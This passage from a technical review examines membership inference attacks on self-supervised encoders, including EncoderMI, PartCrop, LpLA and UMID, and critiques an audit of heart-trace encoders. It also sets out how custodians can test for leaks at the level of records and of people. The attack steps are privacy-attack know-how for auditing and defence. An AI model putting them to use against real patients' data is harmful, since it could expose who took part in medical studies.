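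Liu and Qu adapted the word attack to images by cutting each image into nine patches and comparing the central patch with the other eight. Their attack was 64.5% to 68.6% accurate, worse than EncoderMI but better than the attacks borrowed from classifiers. PartCrop, which first appeared in 2024, extends the idea by comparing part of an object with the whole image. Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) object in *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* that EncoderMI assumes the attacker knows how the encoder was trained, and that it fails on encoders trained by masked reconstruction, which doesn't teach them to place altered copies of an image close together. They noticed that a crop of part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, tended to match a few places in the whole image more sharply if the image was in the training data.

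The attack has five steps:

1. Run the whole image through the encoder and keep the feature map $\chi$, which has a separate list of numbers $\chi_j$ for each of $N$ positions in the image. Many encoders average these lists to produce the final embedding.
2. Crop 128 random pieces, each covering 8% to 20% of the image, and compute an embedding $p_i$ for each piece.
3. Compare each piece with every position and turn the results into proportions, $q_{ij}=e^{\chi_j\cdot p_i}/\sum_k e^{\chi_k\cdot p_i}$.
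4. Measure how far these proportions are from a reference distribution $u$, using $\sum_j u_j\log(u_j/q_{ij})$. With a flat reference this is zero when the piece resembles every position equally, and it grows as the resemblance concentrates on a few. PartCrop repeats the step with a second reference drawn from a bell curve.
5. Sort the resulting 256 numbers and give them to a small neural network that has learned from known members and non-members.

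Zhu and colleagues describe PartCrop as a black-box attack, but it uses the encoder's feature map, which a query service that returns one embedding per image does not reveal. PartCrop is therefore mainly a concern for custodians who share weights.

The paper compares the two attacks on MAE, which learns by masked reconstruction, and on DINO and MoCo, which it classes as contrastive. The attacker knew half of the members and half of the non-members. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 categories, respectively.

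| Encoder | CIFAR-100: EncoderMI | CIFAR-100: PartCrop | Tiny ImageNet: EncoderMI | Tiny ImageNet: PartCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 51.7% | 58.4% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| DINO | 55.5% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| MoCo | 57.3% | 77.2% | 62.3% | 73.8% |

PartCrop is usually the stronger attack, but a custodian who ran only PartCrop on the DINO encoder for Tiny ImageNet would have underestimated the leak by almost eight points. It makes sense to run both attacks and report the larger leak.

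For encoders trained by masked reconstruction, the reconstruction error is a more direct signal of membership. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found that an attack using this error outperformed their baselines on three architectures and three datasets. Sun and colleagues, describing an attack on masked encoders, note that an attacker can train a substitute decoder, so withholding the original may not prevent this attack.

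### The length of an embedding

EncoderMI needs ten queries per image and PartCrop needs 129. Sun and colleagues introduced an attack that needs one, which they call the Embedding Lp-Norm Likelihood Attack, or LpLA. While training an encoder, they noticed that the embeddings of non-members became longer on average than those of members. They define length as

$$L(x)=\lVert v_x\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

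where the $v_k$ are the numbers in the embedding $v_x$. For $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line length. The attacker measures $L$ for some known members and non-members and fits a bell curve to each group. For a new record, the probability of membership is then

$$\Pr(\text{member}\mid x)=\frac{\pi f_m(L(x))}{\pi f_m(L(x))+(1-\pi)f_n(L(x))}$$

where $f_m$ and $f_n$ are the heights of the two curves at that length and $\pi$ is the assumed proportion of members. Sun and colleagues set $\pi$ to one half, so whichever curve is higher decides the answer. If only one candidate in ten is a member, the members' curve has to be nine times as high just to reach even odds.

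The contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so it isn't obvious why length should reveal membership. The difference seems to be a by-product of training. Sun and colleagues observed it but did not derive it, so an evaluator should check on each new encoder whether members' and non-members' embeddings differ in length and, if so, which are shorter.

Their main experiments used three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that compares each image with many others. They trained each encoder on 20,000 images for 2,000 passes, gave the attacker 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, and tested on another 8,000 of each. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used image network:

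| Training images | Attack | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LpLA | 49.6% | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| | EncoderMI | 49.4% | 60.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LpLA | 49.6% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
| | EncoderMI | 51.2% | 62.7% | 94.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LpLA | 50.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| | EncoderMI | 50.7% | 58.3% | 96.5% |

LpLA also lost the least accuracy when the attacker had fewer known members or fewer queries. This is plausible because it only needs to estimate two averages and two spreads. It would suit an attacker who is a partner in a joint project and has a small archive.

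The attack reached 68.1% to 77.9% on the public MoCo v2 encoder, depending on $p$, and 53.5% to 67.4% on MoCo v3. In these tests, members came from ImageNet and non-members from CIFAR-100, so the lengths may partly reflect which dataset an image came from. The most useful $p$ differed between the two encoders, so an evaluator should choose it using the calibration records, not the test records.

Rescaling every embedding to length 1 removes the signal for $p=2$ but does not affect EncoderMI, because rescaling does not change cosine similarity.

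### Testing a name without a picture

Encoders such as CLIP learn from images paired with text, so their training data may contain a face with a name attached. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, introduce UMID, which tests whether a named person was in the training data without using a photograph of them. They intend it for regulators who are allowed to inspect a model's weights but not to handle biometric data. An attacker who has the weights could also use it.

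UMID starts from random noise in place of an image and adjusts the noise, step by step, so that its embedding moves towards the embedding $v_t$ of the name. It repeats this from $n$ random starting points, which gives final embeddings $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(n)}$ with average $\bar v$, and computes two quantities:

$$S_n=v_t\cdot\bar v,\qquad D_n^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v^{(i)}-\bar v\rVert^2$$

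$S_n$ measures how close the runs came to the name, and $D_n^2$ measures how widely they scattered. The runs should end up near the name and one another if the encoder has learned to associate the name with a particular face, and should scatter if the name is unfamiliar.

To decide what counts as unusual, UMID computes the same two quantities for 100 strings of gibberish, which cannot have been in the training data, and trains four anomaly detectors on the results. UMID counts a name as a member if at least three detectors flag it, and does not need shadow models.

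Cheng and colleagues also prove that, with enough runs, the two quantities separate members from non-members. But the proof assumes that a member's name lines up with one direction in the embedding space and a non-member's with none. The experiments are more informative than the theorem because this assumption covers most of what one would want to find out about a real encoder.

UMID was tested on CLIP-style encoders trained from scratch, with 100 celebrities in the training data and 100 others held out. With a ResNet-50 image network and a single photograph of each member, it was 91.7% accurate from text alone. It found 98.2% of the members, and 86.3% of those it flagged were members, which implies that it also flagged about 16% of the non-members. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when the image network was a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. On encoders for speech and text, with one recording per person,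 accuracy was 91.3% for LibriSpeech and 81.8% for the more varied Common Voice collection.

In a further test where only a tenth of the candidates were members, UMID found 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At those rates, about three in four of the people flagged would be members. This result is more useful than the balanced accuracy, although the test included too few people to measure false-positive rates below 1% reliably.

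UMID is "text-only" in that the user supplies only text, but it still has to compute gradients through the encoder, so it does not work against an ordinary query service. The gibberish is also a questionable baseline for real names, because a common name that never appeared beside a face may still behave differently from a string of random characters. This could account for some of the false alarms. A similar attack might use a sentence from a patient's report to query an encoder that a hospital trained on scans paired with written reports, but Cheng and colleagues did not test medical encoders.

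### Running the test

A custodian testing its own encoder has an advantage over any attacker, since it knows exactly which records went into training. It can proceed as follows:

1. **Collect members and non-members.** Draw a random sample of training records, and an equal or larger sample of records that the custodian set aside before training. Both should come from the same hospitals, machines and years, or the attack may detect those differences instead of membership.
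2. **Decide whether to train shadow encoders.** If the threat model includes an attacker with known members, use the real ones. Otherwise, follow Liu and Qu's method: split 20,000 auxiliary images in half, train an encoder on one half, and treat the other half as non-members.
3. **Compute every signal that the exchange exposes.** With shared weights, this means similarity, parts, length, raw embeddings and, for masked encoders, reconstruction error.
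4. **Calibrate on one part of the records.** Fit the attack classifier and choose the thresholds here, including one for each false-positive rate that the report will state.
5. **Report on the rest.** Give the AUROC, the true-positive rate at each stated false-positive rate, and the number of people behind each figure.

The attack with real members should come first because it takes less compute and is usually stronger. Shadow encoders are worth training only if that attack succeeds and the custodian wants to know whether an outsider could repeat it.

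Thresholds in particular may not transfer from a shadow encoder to the target. Zhu and colleagues calibrated PartCrop on a MoCo encoder trained on one image collection and applied it to an encoder trained on another. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it worked nearly as well as before (74.3% and 78.6% accuracy). Between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it flagged almost every image as a member in one direction (52.9% accuracy). In the other direction, it found only 13% of the members but raised no false alarms (56.5% accuracy). These last two accuracies are similar, but only in the second case could an attacker rely on every positive result. Reporting the AUROC and the true-positive rate at a few fixed false-positive rates would have shown the difference.

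Published results often omit the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues list it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but their values match, to within rounding, $0.1\%\times\text{precision}/(1-\text{precision})$. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this formula gives the true-positive rate at the ordinary threshold, scaled down in proportion to the false-positive rate. The values therefore add no information about how the attack performs when false alarms are rare, and cannot show whether a few records are highly exposed.

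### Do better encoders leak more?

Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experiments that more useful encoders usually leak more. If true, this would be a problem for custodians, who mostly share encoders because they are useful. To measure usefulness, the researchers classified each test image using the 20 training images with the closest embeddings. The results below are for CIFAR-100 with two smaller networks, and "raw embedding" is the attack that feeds the embedding to a neural network.

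| Network | Version | Usefulness | EncoderMI | Raw embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| | MoCo v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| | MoCo v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| | MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| | MoCo v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

Usefulness and leakage rise together overall, but not between every pair of versions. From v2 to v3, the ResNet-18 encoder leaked much more without becoming more useful. From v1 to v2, the ViT-Small encoder became over nine points more useful, while both attacks still performed close to random guessing. Leakage seems to depend on something about the version besides how useful the encoder is.

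MoCo v2 altered the training images more strongly and added a second layer to the projection head, which developers discard after training. MoCo v3 changed the loss, compared each image with the rest of its batch instead of with a stored queue of earlier embeddings, and added a prediction head, which is also discarded. Sun and colleagues also raised the batch size from 256 to 512 for v3. They did not test these changes separately, so any of them could be responsible for the extra leakage.

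In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that training DINO on CIFAR-100 for 1,600 passes instead of 800 lowered its classification accuracy from 57.1% to 47.0% and raised the accuracy of the PartCrop membership inference attack from 58.1% to 60.6%. A custodian who stopped at 800 passes would therefore have had a more accurate encoder that leaked slightly less about which records it was trained on.

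There is better evidence that larger encoders are easier to attack. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised EncoderMI's accuracy against MoCo v3 on CIFAR-100 from 74.7% to 94.6%. Zhu and colleagues also found that PartCrop generally did better against larger encoders in experiments on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs. This is expected, because a larger network has more room to store details of individual images.

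Studies also disagree about MoCo v1. Sun and colleagues found that no attack worked against it, while Liu and Qu's EncoderMI was 91.4% accurate against the same version and ResNet-18 network. Liu and Qu trained on 10,000 images and Sun and colleagues on 20,000, which might explain some of the gap. But Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 MoCo encoder on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and EncoderMI was still 60.8% accurate against it.

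The stored queue is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues reduced it from the official 65,536 embeddings to 16,384, whereas Liu and Qu kept the default settings. If those settings included the official queue size, the queue would have held each of Liu and Qu's 10,000 images six or seven times. Nobody seems to have tested whether this matters. Until someone does, a custodian should not treat MoCo v1 as safe, or take any published accuracy as an estimate for its own encoder.

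### What raises leakage

**Many passes over the data** raise leakage fairly consistently. Liu and Qu found that the average similarity between altered copies rose during training for members and fell for non-members. The effect may level off, though. Doubling the number of passes from 800 to 1,600 raised PartCrop's accuracy from 74.6% to 77.2% for MoCo and from 56.9% to 58.4% for MAE. Both encoders had already seen every image hundreds of times before the doubling, so these figures are weak evidence about an encoder that makes only a few passes.

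Encoders trained on smaller datasets also tend to leak more, though not always. Liu and Qu found that EncoderMI became more accurate as they trained the encoder on fewer images. Zhu and colleagues tested PartCrop on encoders trained on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet-1K. As the training set grew, PartCrop's accuracy fell for MAE, rose and then fell for DINO, and rose throughout for MoCo, reaching 66.0%. Its accuracy on MoCo dropped, to 51.4%, only when they attacked an encoder trained on about 13 million images.

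Their explanation is that MoCo trains the encoder to distinguish each image from every other, so with more images it has to pick up finer details. The number of training updates could instead explain the result. They kept the same training settings for each set, and if these included the number of passes, the encoder trained on 1% of the images had about a hundredth as many updates and may not have learned enough to leak membership information.

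The 13-million-image result is the closest in scale to a large medical encoder such as NeuroVFM, which was trained on 5.24 million scans. It suggests that average leakage at that scale could be low. But a small group of records could be easy to identify even when overall accuracy is 51.4%. The result also may not apply to hospital scans, which look far more alike than the photographs in ImageNet.

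Weak alterations during training also matter, at least for MoCo. When Zhu and colleagues blended pairs of training images, PartCrop's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.2% to 56.9%. Random rotation reduced it only to 73.9%. Blending two chest X-rays might destroy the signs that doctors look for, so a hospital would have to check how blending affected the encoder's usefulness.

The number of photographs per person made little difference to UMID's accuracy. With ResNet-50, it was 91.7% with one photograph of each member and 90.3% with 75. Someone who contributed only one scan therefore has little reason to feel safe, though an attacker who holds several of a person's records can combine their scores.

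The evidence that rare records leak more comes mainly from Song and Raghunathan's work on text. The image studies report averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether an unusual scan is more exposed than an ordinary one. After running the attack, a custodian can check with almost no extra work whether the few dozen highest-scoring members share a rare diagnosis, an implant or an unusual scanner. If they do, the custodian should repeat the test on that group alone, using non-members with the same feature for comparison.

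## Testing whether a person took part in training

A day of heart monitoring can give an encoder thousands of overlapping ten-second windows from one patient. Most attackers, such as an insurer, would want to know whether the patient took part at all, not whether a particular window was in the training data. Here, a person is a member if any of their data was in the training set, whichever of their records the attacker holds.

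Concerns that others could infer who took part in a study predate encoders. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) recounts how researchers showed that someone who had a person's genome could use a genetic study's published summary statistics to infer whether that person was in it. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from public websites.

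An auditor who tests people instead of records has to split the data by person. If the auditor splits windows at random, most patients end up on both sides. The "non-members" are then people who did take part, and a strong attack on participation can appear no better than guessing. Splitting by recording may not be enough either. *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)* (Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues, 2020) describes 18 long heart recordings from 15 people, one of whom wore the recorder three times. All three of his recordings have to go on the same side of the split.

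### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker with many records of one person can succeed even if each record says very little. Suppose members' windows score slightly higher than non-members' on average. Let $\delta$ be that gap, measured in standard deviations of a single window's score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two windows from the same person. If the scores follow bell curves and the attacker averages $n$ windows per person, then

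$$d_n=\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}},\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_n}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d_n$ is the gap after averaging and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of only a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUROC is as follows:

| Windows per person | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.760 | 0.692 | 0.585 |
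| 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.755 | 0.588 |

Windows from one person's heart trace are never independent, so averaging the attack's scores over many of them doesn't take it from near guessing to near certainty, as it would if they were. Some people have unusually clean traces that any encoder reconstructs well, whether or not they were in the training data, and averaging doesn't remove this effect. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between windows, 2,000 windows are equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

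The result also depends on how the attacker combines the windows. Suppose one of three independent windows is 20 times as likely to come from a member as from a non-member, and the other two are each 0.8 times as likely. A majority vote would classify the person as a non-member, but multiplying the ratios gives 12.8, fairly strong evidence of membership. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) argues against reducing comparisons to binary votes for this reason, and stresses separating the membership signal from differences in query difficulty.

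Pooling can work very well in practice. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict the next stretch of a signal, such as a brain recording. Their person-level attacks often achieved perfect detection, and the models were more vulnerable when fewer people had contributed training data. They chose the people for training at random and took non-members from the rest of the same dataset, so a difference between datasets cannot explain the result. Encoders may be harder to attack, because an embedding, unlike a forecast, can't be compared with what happened.

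How a person's records relate to each other can also indicate whether that person took part in training. *SLMIA-SR* (2023) attacks speaker-recognition models, which learn to place recordings of one voice close together and far from other voices. The attack measures how similar a speaker's recordings are to each other and how far they are from other speakers' recordings, on the hypothesis that models do both better for speakers they trained on. It may work poorly on encoders whose contrastive training pushes apart two windows from the same patient.

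### An audit of heart-trace encoders

The most direct evidence on shared medical encoders comes from the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, who trained four kinds of encoder separately on each of five public datasets. Two of them, SimCLR and TS2Vec, learn contrastively; TS2Vec also compares signals at several time resolutions. The other two learn by masked reconstruction, one with a convolutional network and one with a transformer.

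All five datasets come from PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals. Nemcova and colleagues made BUTQDB with a single model of wearable recorder. CHFDB (the *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*) covers 15 patients with severe heart failure. LTDB (the *MIT-BIH Long-Term ECG Database*, 1999) has seven recordings, and MITDB (the *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*) has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Beth Israel Hospital in Boston contributed to CHFDB, LTDB and MITDB. SHAREE, according to PhysioNet, covers 139 patients with high blood pressure at one hospital in Naples.

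Wang and colleagues gave the attacker three kinds of access:

- **Scores only.** For each window the attacker sees a reconstruction error, averaged over eight masks, or the similarity between two altered copies. The attacker averages the 50 most member-like scores from up to 2,000 windows per person.
- **Pooled statistics.** The attacker computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 90th percentile of a person's scores, and gives them to a small neural network that has learned from people of known status.
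- **Embeddings.** The attacker averages the embeddings of a person's windows and measures how close the result is to the embeddings of known members.

If $e_1,\dots,e_T$ are the embeddings of a person's windows, the embedding attack computes

$$\bar e=\frac{e_1+\dots+e_T}{T},\qquad D_j=\lVert \bar e-r_j\rVert,\qquad \text{score}=-\frac{D_1+\dots+D_k}{k}$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the $k$ known members' averaged embeddings that lie nearest to $\bar e$, and each $D_j$ is a straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues set $k$ to 5. The minus sign makes a person who is close to known members score higher.

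Each cell below gives the AUROC with scores only, then with embeddings.

| Training dataset | People | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 15 | 0.912 / 1.000 | 0.778 / 1.000 | 0.944 / 0.750 | 0.556 / 0.610 |
| CHFDB | 15 | 0.580 / 1.000 | 0.600 / 1.000 | 0.760 / 0.710 | 0.720 / 0.550 |
| LTDB | 7 | 0.594 / 0.750 | 0.556 / 0.680 | 0.533 / 0.520 | 0.574 / 0.510 |
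| MITDB | 47 | 0.639 / 0.680 | 0.647 / 0.660 | 0.563 / 0.550 | 0.606 / 0.540 |
| SHAREE | 139 | 0.637 / 0.690 | 0.556 / 0.680 | 0.490 / 0.580 | 0.599 / 0.520 |

Embeddings from the contrastive encoders separated members from non-members perfectly on BUTQDB and CHFDB, but only moderately on the two larger cohorts. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the embedding attack on SimCLR still identified 35% of members in MITDB and 26% in SHAREE. For the convolutional masked encoder, reconstruction errors usually revealed more about membership than embeddings did, most clearly on BUTQDB, so withholding the embeddings while still returning the errors would have been the wrong precaution.

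Training a network on the pooled statistics helped in some cases and hurt in others. For the convolutional masked encoder, it raised the AUROC from 0.490 to 0.667 on SHAREE but lowered it from 0.944 to 0.722 on BUTQDB. Wang and colleagues suggest that on BUTQDB the signal is concentrated in a single score, so adding the other statistics obscures it.

### What the attack may be recognising

The non-members in these tests came from other datasets. For an encoder trained on CHFDB, for example, the members were CHFDB patients and the non-members were people from a mixture of the other datasets. Wang and colleagues say, both when they set out the threat and when they discuss limitations, that this choice may confuse participation with recording equipment or hospital. That contradicts their claim, in describing the experiments, that mixing the datasets "removes trivial dataset-specific cues".

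The warning is right and the second description is wrong, because mixing adds variety among the non-members but every member still comes from one dataset. An attack can therefore identify members by anything they all share, such as severe heart failure in CHFDB or the same model of recorder in BUTQDB. The datasets also had different original sampling rates, from 128 to 1,000 readings a second, and converting them to a common rate can leave traces that an encoder picks up.

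The nearest-neighbour attack is particularly prone to this problem because it compares the target with *other* members. A patient with severe heart failure whose data was not used to train the encoder would probably still have an embedding near those of the known members, who all have heart failure, so the attack would wrongly classify her as a member. Contrastive training alone also seems unlikely to gather different members together, since it pushes different windows apart.

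Dataset recognition does not fully explain the results. SHAREE's patients all came from one hospital and all had high blood pressure, so an encoder that sorted people by dataset should have made them easy to pick out, but the AUROC was only 0.69. Small cohort size does not fully explain the perfect scores either, because LTDB is the smallest cohort and its best AUROC was 0.750.

Recording length also biases the score-only attack. MITDB's half-hour recordings supplied about 400 windows each, whereas a day-long recording reaches the limit of 2,000. If every window's score came from the same normal distribution, the 50 highest of 2,000 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the 50 highest of 400 about 1.7. People with longer recordings therefore look more like members, regardless of what data the encoder trained on. Taking the same number of windows from everyone would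 fix this.

### How few people the audit tested

The five datasets contain almost three million windows but only 223 people, and the relevant sample size is the number of people. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people were in each test, but the numbers can be estimated from the embedding attack's true-positive rates. These are all multiples of one-seventh on BUTQDB and CHFDB, one-third on LTDB, one-twenty-third on MITDB and one-sixty-ninth on SHAREE. Those denominators are about half of each cohort. LTDB would then have had at most four people left as known members, too few for an attack that uses the five nearest known members.

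If the test compared seven members with seven non-members, a perfect ranking would arise by chance only once in 3,432 tries. The separation on BUTQDB and CHFDB is therefore probably real, whatever caused it. But the test is too small to establish the true-positive or false-positive rate. With 95% confidence intervals, identifying all seven members is compatible with a true-positive rate anywhere from 59% to 100%, and raising no false alarms among seven non-members is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 41%.

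The samples are too small to support the stated 1% false-positive rate. With seven non-members for calibration, even a threshold set just above their highest score gives a new non-member a one-in-eight chance of exceeding it. Even for SHAREE, the other four datasets contain only 84 people to split between calibration and testing. Wang and colleagues also calculate attacker advantage by subtracting the 1% target rather than the observed false-positive rate, so readers cannot work out the actual rate.

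Comparisons between kinds of access are unreliable for the same reason. The score-only result of 0.944 on BUTQDB equals 17/18, and its true-positive rate was two-thirds. Three members and six non-members would produce those figures if one of the 18 member/non-member pairs were ranked in the wrong order. The embedding result of 0.750 seems to come from a test group of a different size, so some of the gap between the two results may be due to who was in each test.

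### Checks for a person-level audit

For the most valuable check, the custodian must choose people at random before training and hold out all of their records. A record-level test holds out individual records instead, but in both tests the non-members must come from the same sources as the members. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often train on nearly everyone in a cohort, which leaves almost nobody to hold out. A custodian in that position could audit the method by training a second encoder on half of the cohort, though an encoder trained on fewer people may leak more than the one the custodian shares.

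Patients who arrive after training can be a misleading comparison group, because time alone can separate them from the patients used in training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" attacks, which never query the model, on eight published evaluation datasets for models of text and images. The blind attacks beat the best reported attack on every dataset. In a set of Wikipedia passages where the members were older than the non-members, a classifier that only looked at word use found 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack that used the model. With scientific articles just one month apart, the blind attack still found slightly more members, 2.7% compared with 2.5%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

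An auditor of heart-trace encoders can run a blind attack too. It might use recording length, noise, heart rate and frequency content, and the auditor should train it on some people and score it on others. If the attack separates members from non-members, the test is flawed, because the encoder's apparent leak could simply reflect these differences between the recordings. Matching members and non-members on average isn't enough. Das and colleagues examined an image collection with non-members chosen to resemble members, and a blind attack still found 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack. Groups that look alike overall can still differ in their unusual cases, which are the ones that matter at low false-positive rates.

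The auditor should then repeat the original attack on an encoder trained without the target people. If the nearest-neighbour attack still scores 1.000, their participation in training cannot explain the score. Retraining would take little compute for the encoders in the heart-trace audit, which trained for only 30 passes over small datasets. For an encoder that took weeks to train, the auditor can use a smaller copy or an unrelated public encoder, though the comparison is rougher.

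Confidence intervals should use the person as the unit of analysis. One method is to draw a thousand random samples of people with replacement, keeping each person's windows together, and recalculate the result for each sample. Training should also be repeated with several random seeds, since Wang and colleagues used only one. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 non-members and no false alarms among them. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* describes how to derive thresholds without held-out data while keeping false alarms at or below a stated rate. This could help when the cohort is small, but the auditor would still want real non-members to confirm that the derivation holds for the encoder being tested.

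### Membership as cause and effect

A same-source control group and a second encoder are both ways to isolate the effect of training on someone. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, define memorisation as this effect. Each record $i$ has two possible attack scores, $Y_i(1)$ if it was in the training data and $Y_i(0)$ if it was not, and memorisation is the average of $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. Only one of the two scores is ever observed, as in a medical trial where each patient receives either the drug or the placebo. The definition extends to people if including someone means including all of their records.

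Even and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a record was used in training. Retraining the model many times, with and without randomly chosen records, resembles a randomised trial. Training once on a random selection takes much less computation, but each included record changes the model that scores all the others. They prove that this distorts the results little if no single record affects the model much, which is plausible for an encoder trained on a million patients but doubtful for one trained on fifteen. Testing a finished model on whatever members and non-members are available resembles an observational study, where the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training. The heart-trace audit used this third method.

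In an observational study, reweighting can sometimes correct for the difference between the groups. Let $m$ be the number of members and $\bar Y_{\text{members}}$ their average attack score. For each non-member $j$, let $Y_j$ be the attack score and $p_j$ the estimated probability that a record with the same features belongs to a member. The corrected effect is

$$\text{effect}=\bar Y_{\text{members}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-members}}w_j\,Y_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

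so non-members who resemble members count for more. In this invented example, two models of heart recorder give different attack scores:

| Recorder | Members | Their average score | Non-members | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.65 |
| B | 10 | 0.40 | 90 | 0.35 |

Members average 0.67 overall and non-members 0.38, an apparent effect of 0.29. But someone with recorder A has a 90% chance of being a member, so each non-member with recorder A gets a weight of 9, and each with recorder B gets one-ninth. The weighted non-member average is 0.62, which reduces the effect to 0.05, the true gap for either recorder.

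Even and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model that they had trained further on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. The attack had an AUROC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, and about 0.6 when they were held-out Biden titles. The correction lowered the first figure to roughly 0.6. In another experiment, differential privacy during training mathematically limited how well any attack could do, and the uncorrected result exceeded that limit, which is impossible for a real leak.

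The correction would be most useful when members and non-members differ greatly, but it fails there because it needs some non-members who resemble each kind of member. If no non-member used recorder A, for example, there is no one to give extra weight to. The classifier that estimates the probabilities $p_j$ is in effect a blind attack, so the better the blind attack works, the less the correction can do. If CHFDB is the only source of patients with severe heart failure, reweighting the other datasets cannot show the effect of training on those patients.

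### When recognising the hospital is the disclosure

Wang and colleagues respond to the charge of confounding by arguing that, in a project spanning several institutions, identifying a recording as coming from a contributing hospital is itself a privacy risk. This is reasonable, since a hospital may want to keep its participation secret and a patient may not want anyone to know where they were treated. But showing that a recording comes from a contributing hospital requires different evidence from showing that a particular person took part in training.

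| Claim | Suitable non-members | Encoder for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| This person took part in training | Held-out people from the same hospital | One trained on the same hospital without this person |
| This hospital contributed data | Similar patients at hospitals that did not contribute | One trained without this hospital |
| This recording resembles those from a certain hospital | Patients at other hospitals | None, since a blind attack may be enough |

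The heart-trace audit supports the third claim. The nearest-neighbour attack provides little evidence for the second, because an attacker who already holds known members from a cohort knows that the cohort contributed. The score-only attack relies much less on known members, so its results are more relevant. Its AUROC of 0.944 on BUTQDB might mean that an encoder's errors reveal whose data it learned from, or that traces from that recorder are easy to reconstruct. Training an encoder without BUTQDB would settle which. When several organisations train together, a further claim is that an attacker can tell which of them holds a person's data. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) notes that earlier person-level attacks could not do this precisely.

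A more radical objection, that same-source tests measure nothing private, does not account for attackers who don't already know a person's diagnosis. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) imagines a model trained only on people with lung cancer. If the non-members also have lung cancer, a successful attack reveals only who was randomly selected for training, which is not sensitive. That is true of the people in the test, but an employer who has an old scan of an applicant would learn of the cancer by learning that the applicant is a member. The same-source test measures whether an attacker can detect membership, and the custodian has to judge separately what membership would reveal to someone without the hospital's records.

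That judgement is harder for heart traces, because an attacker needs the target's trace to run the attack, and a cardiologist may already be able to see severe heart failure in it. In that case the attacker could have worked out the diagnosis without the encoder, and the attack reveals only the person's link to the hospital or study.

### A same-source test on health records

The 2025 memorisation study by Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes and was trained on the public MIMIC-IV dataset. The study used the better kind of control group, drawing members and non-members from the training and test portions of that dataset, 10,000 samples in all. The attack looked at the codes in each patient's record that the model considered least likely, on the theory that the model would assign even unusual codes a higher probability if it had trained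 on that record. Members scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with up to 1,024 codes per patient.

The perfect scores on heart traces would not necessarily also vanish with same-source non-members. The studies differ in the type of model, the attack and the size of the training group, and Johansson and colleagues found near-perfect attacks with same-source non-members on other medical signals. Tonekaboni and colleagues also did not report a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so the average could hide a few exposed patients.

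One study went further than most by testing whether a sensitive prediction came from memory of a patient or from general medical knowledge. One test changed only the patient's age in the record. If the model then stopped predicting a diagnosis such as alcohol abuse, the researchers treated this as a sign that it had memorised the patient. That inference is weak because alcohol abuse varies with age. Comparison with a model trained without that patient would be a more direct test. The researchers also looked at patients over 85, about 5% of the collection, and found no case in which the model passed their threshold for predicting a sensitive diagnosis.

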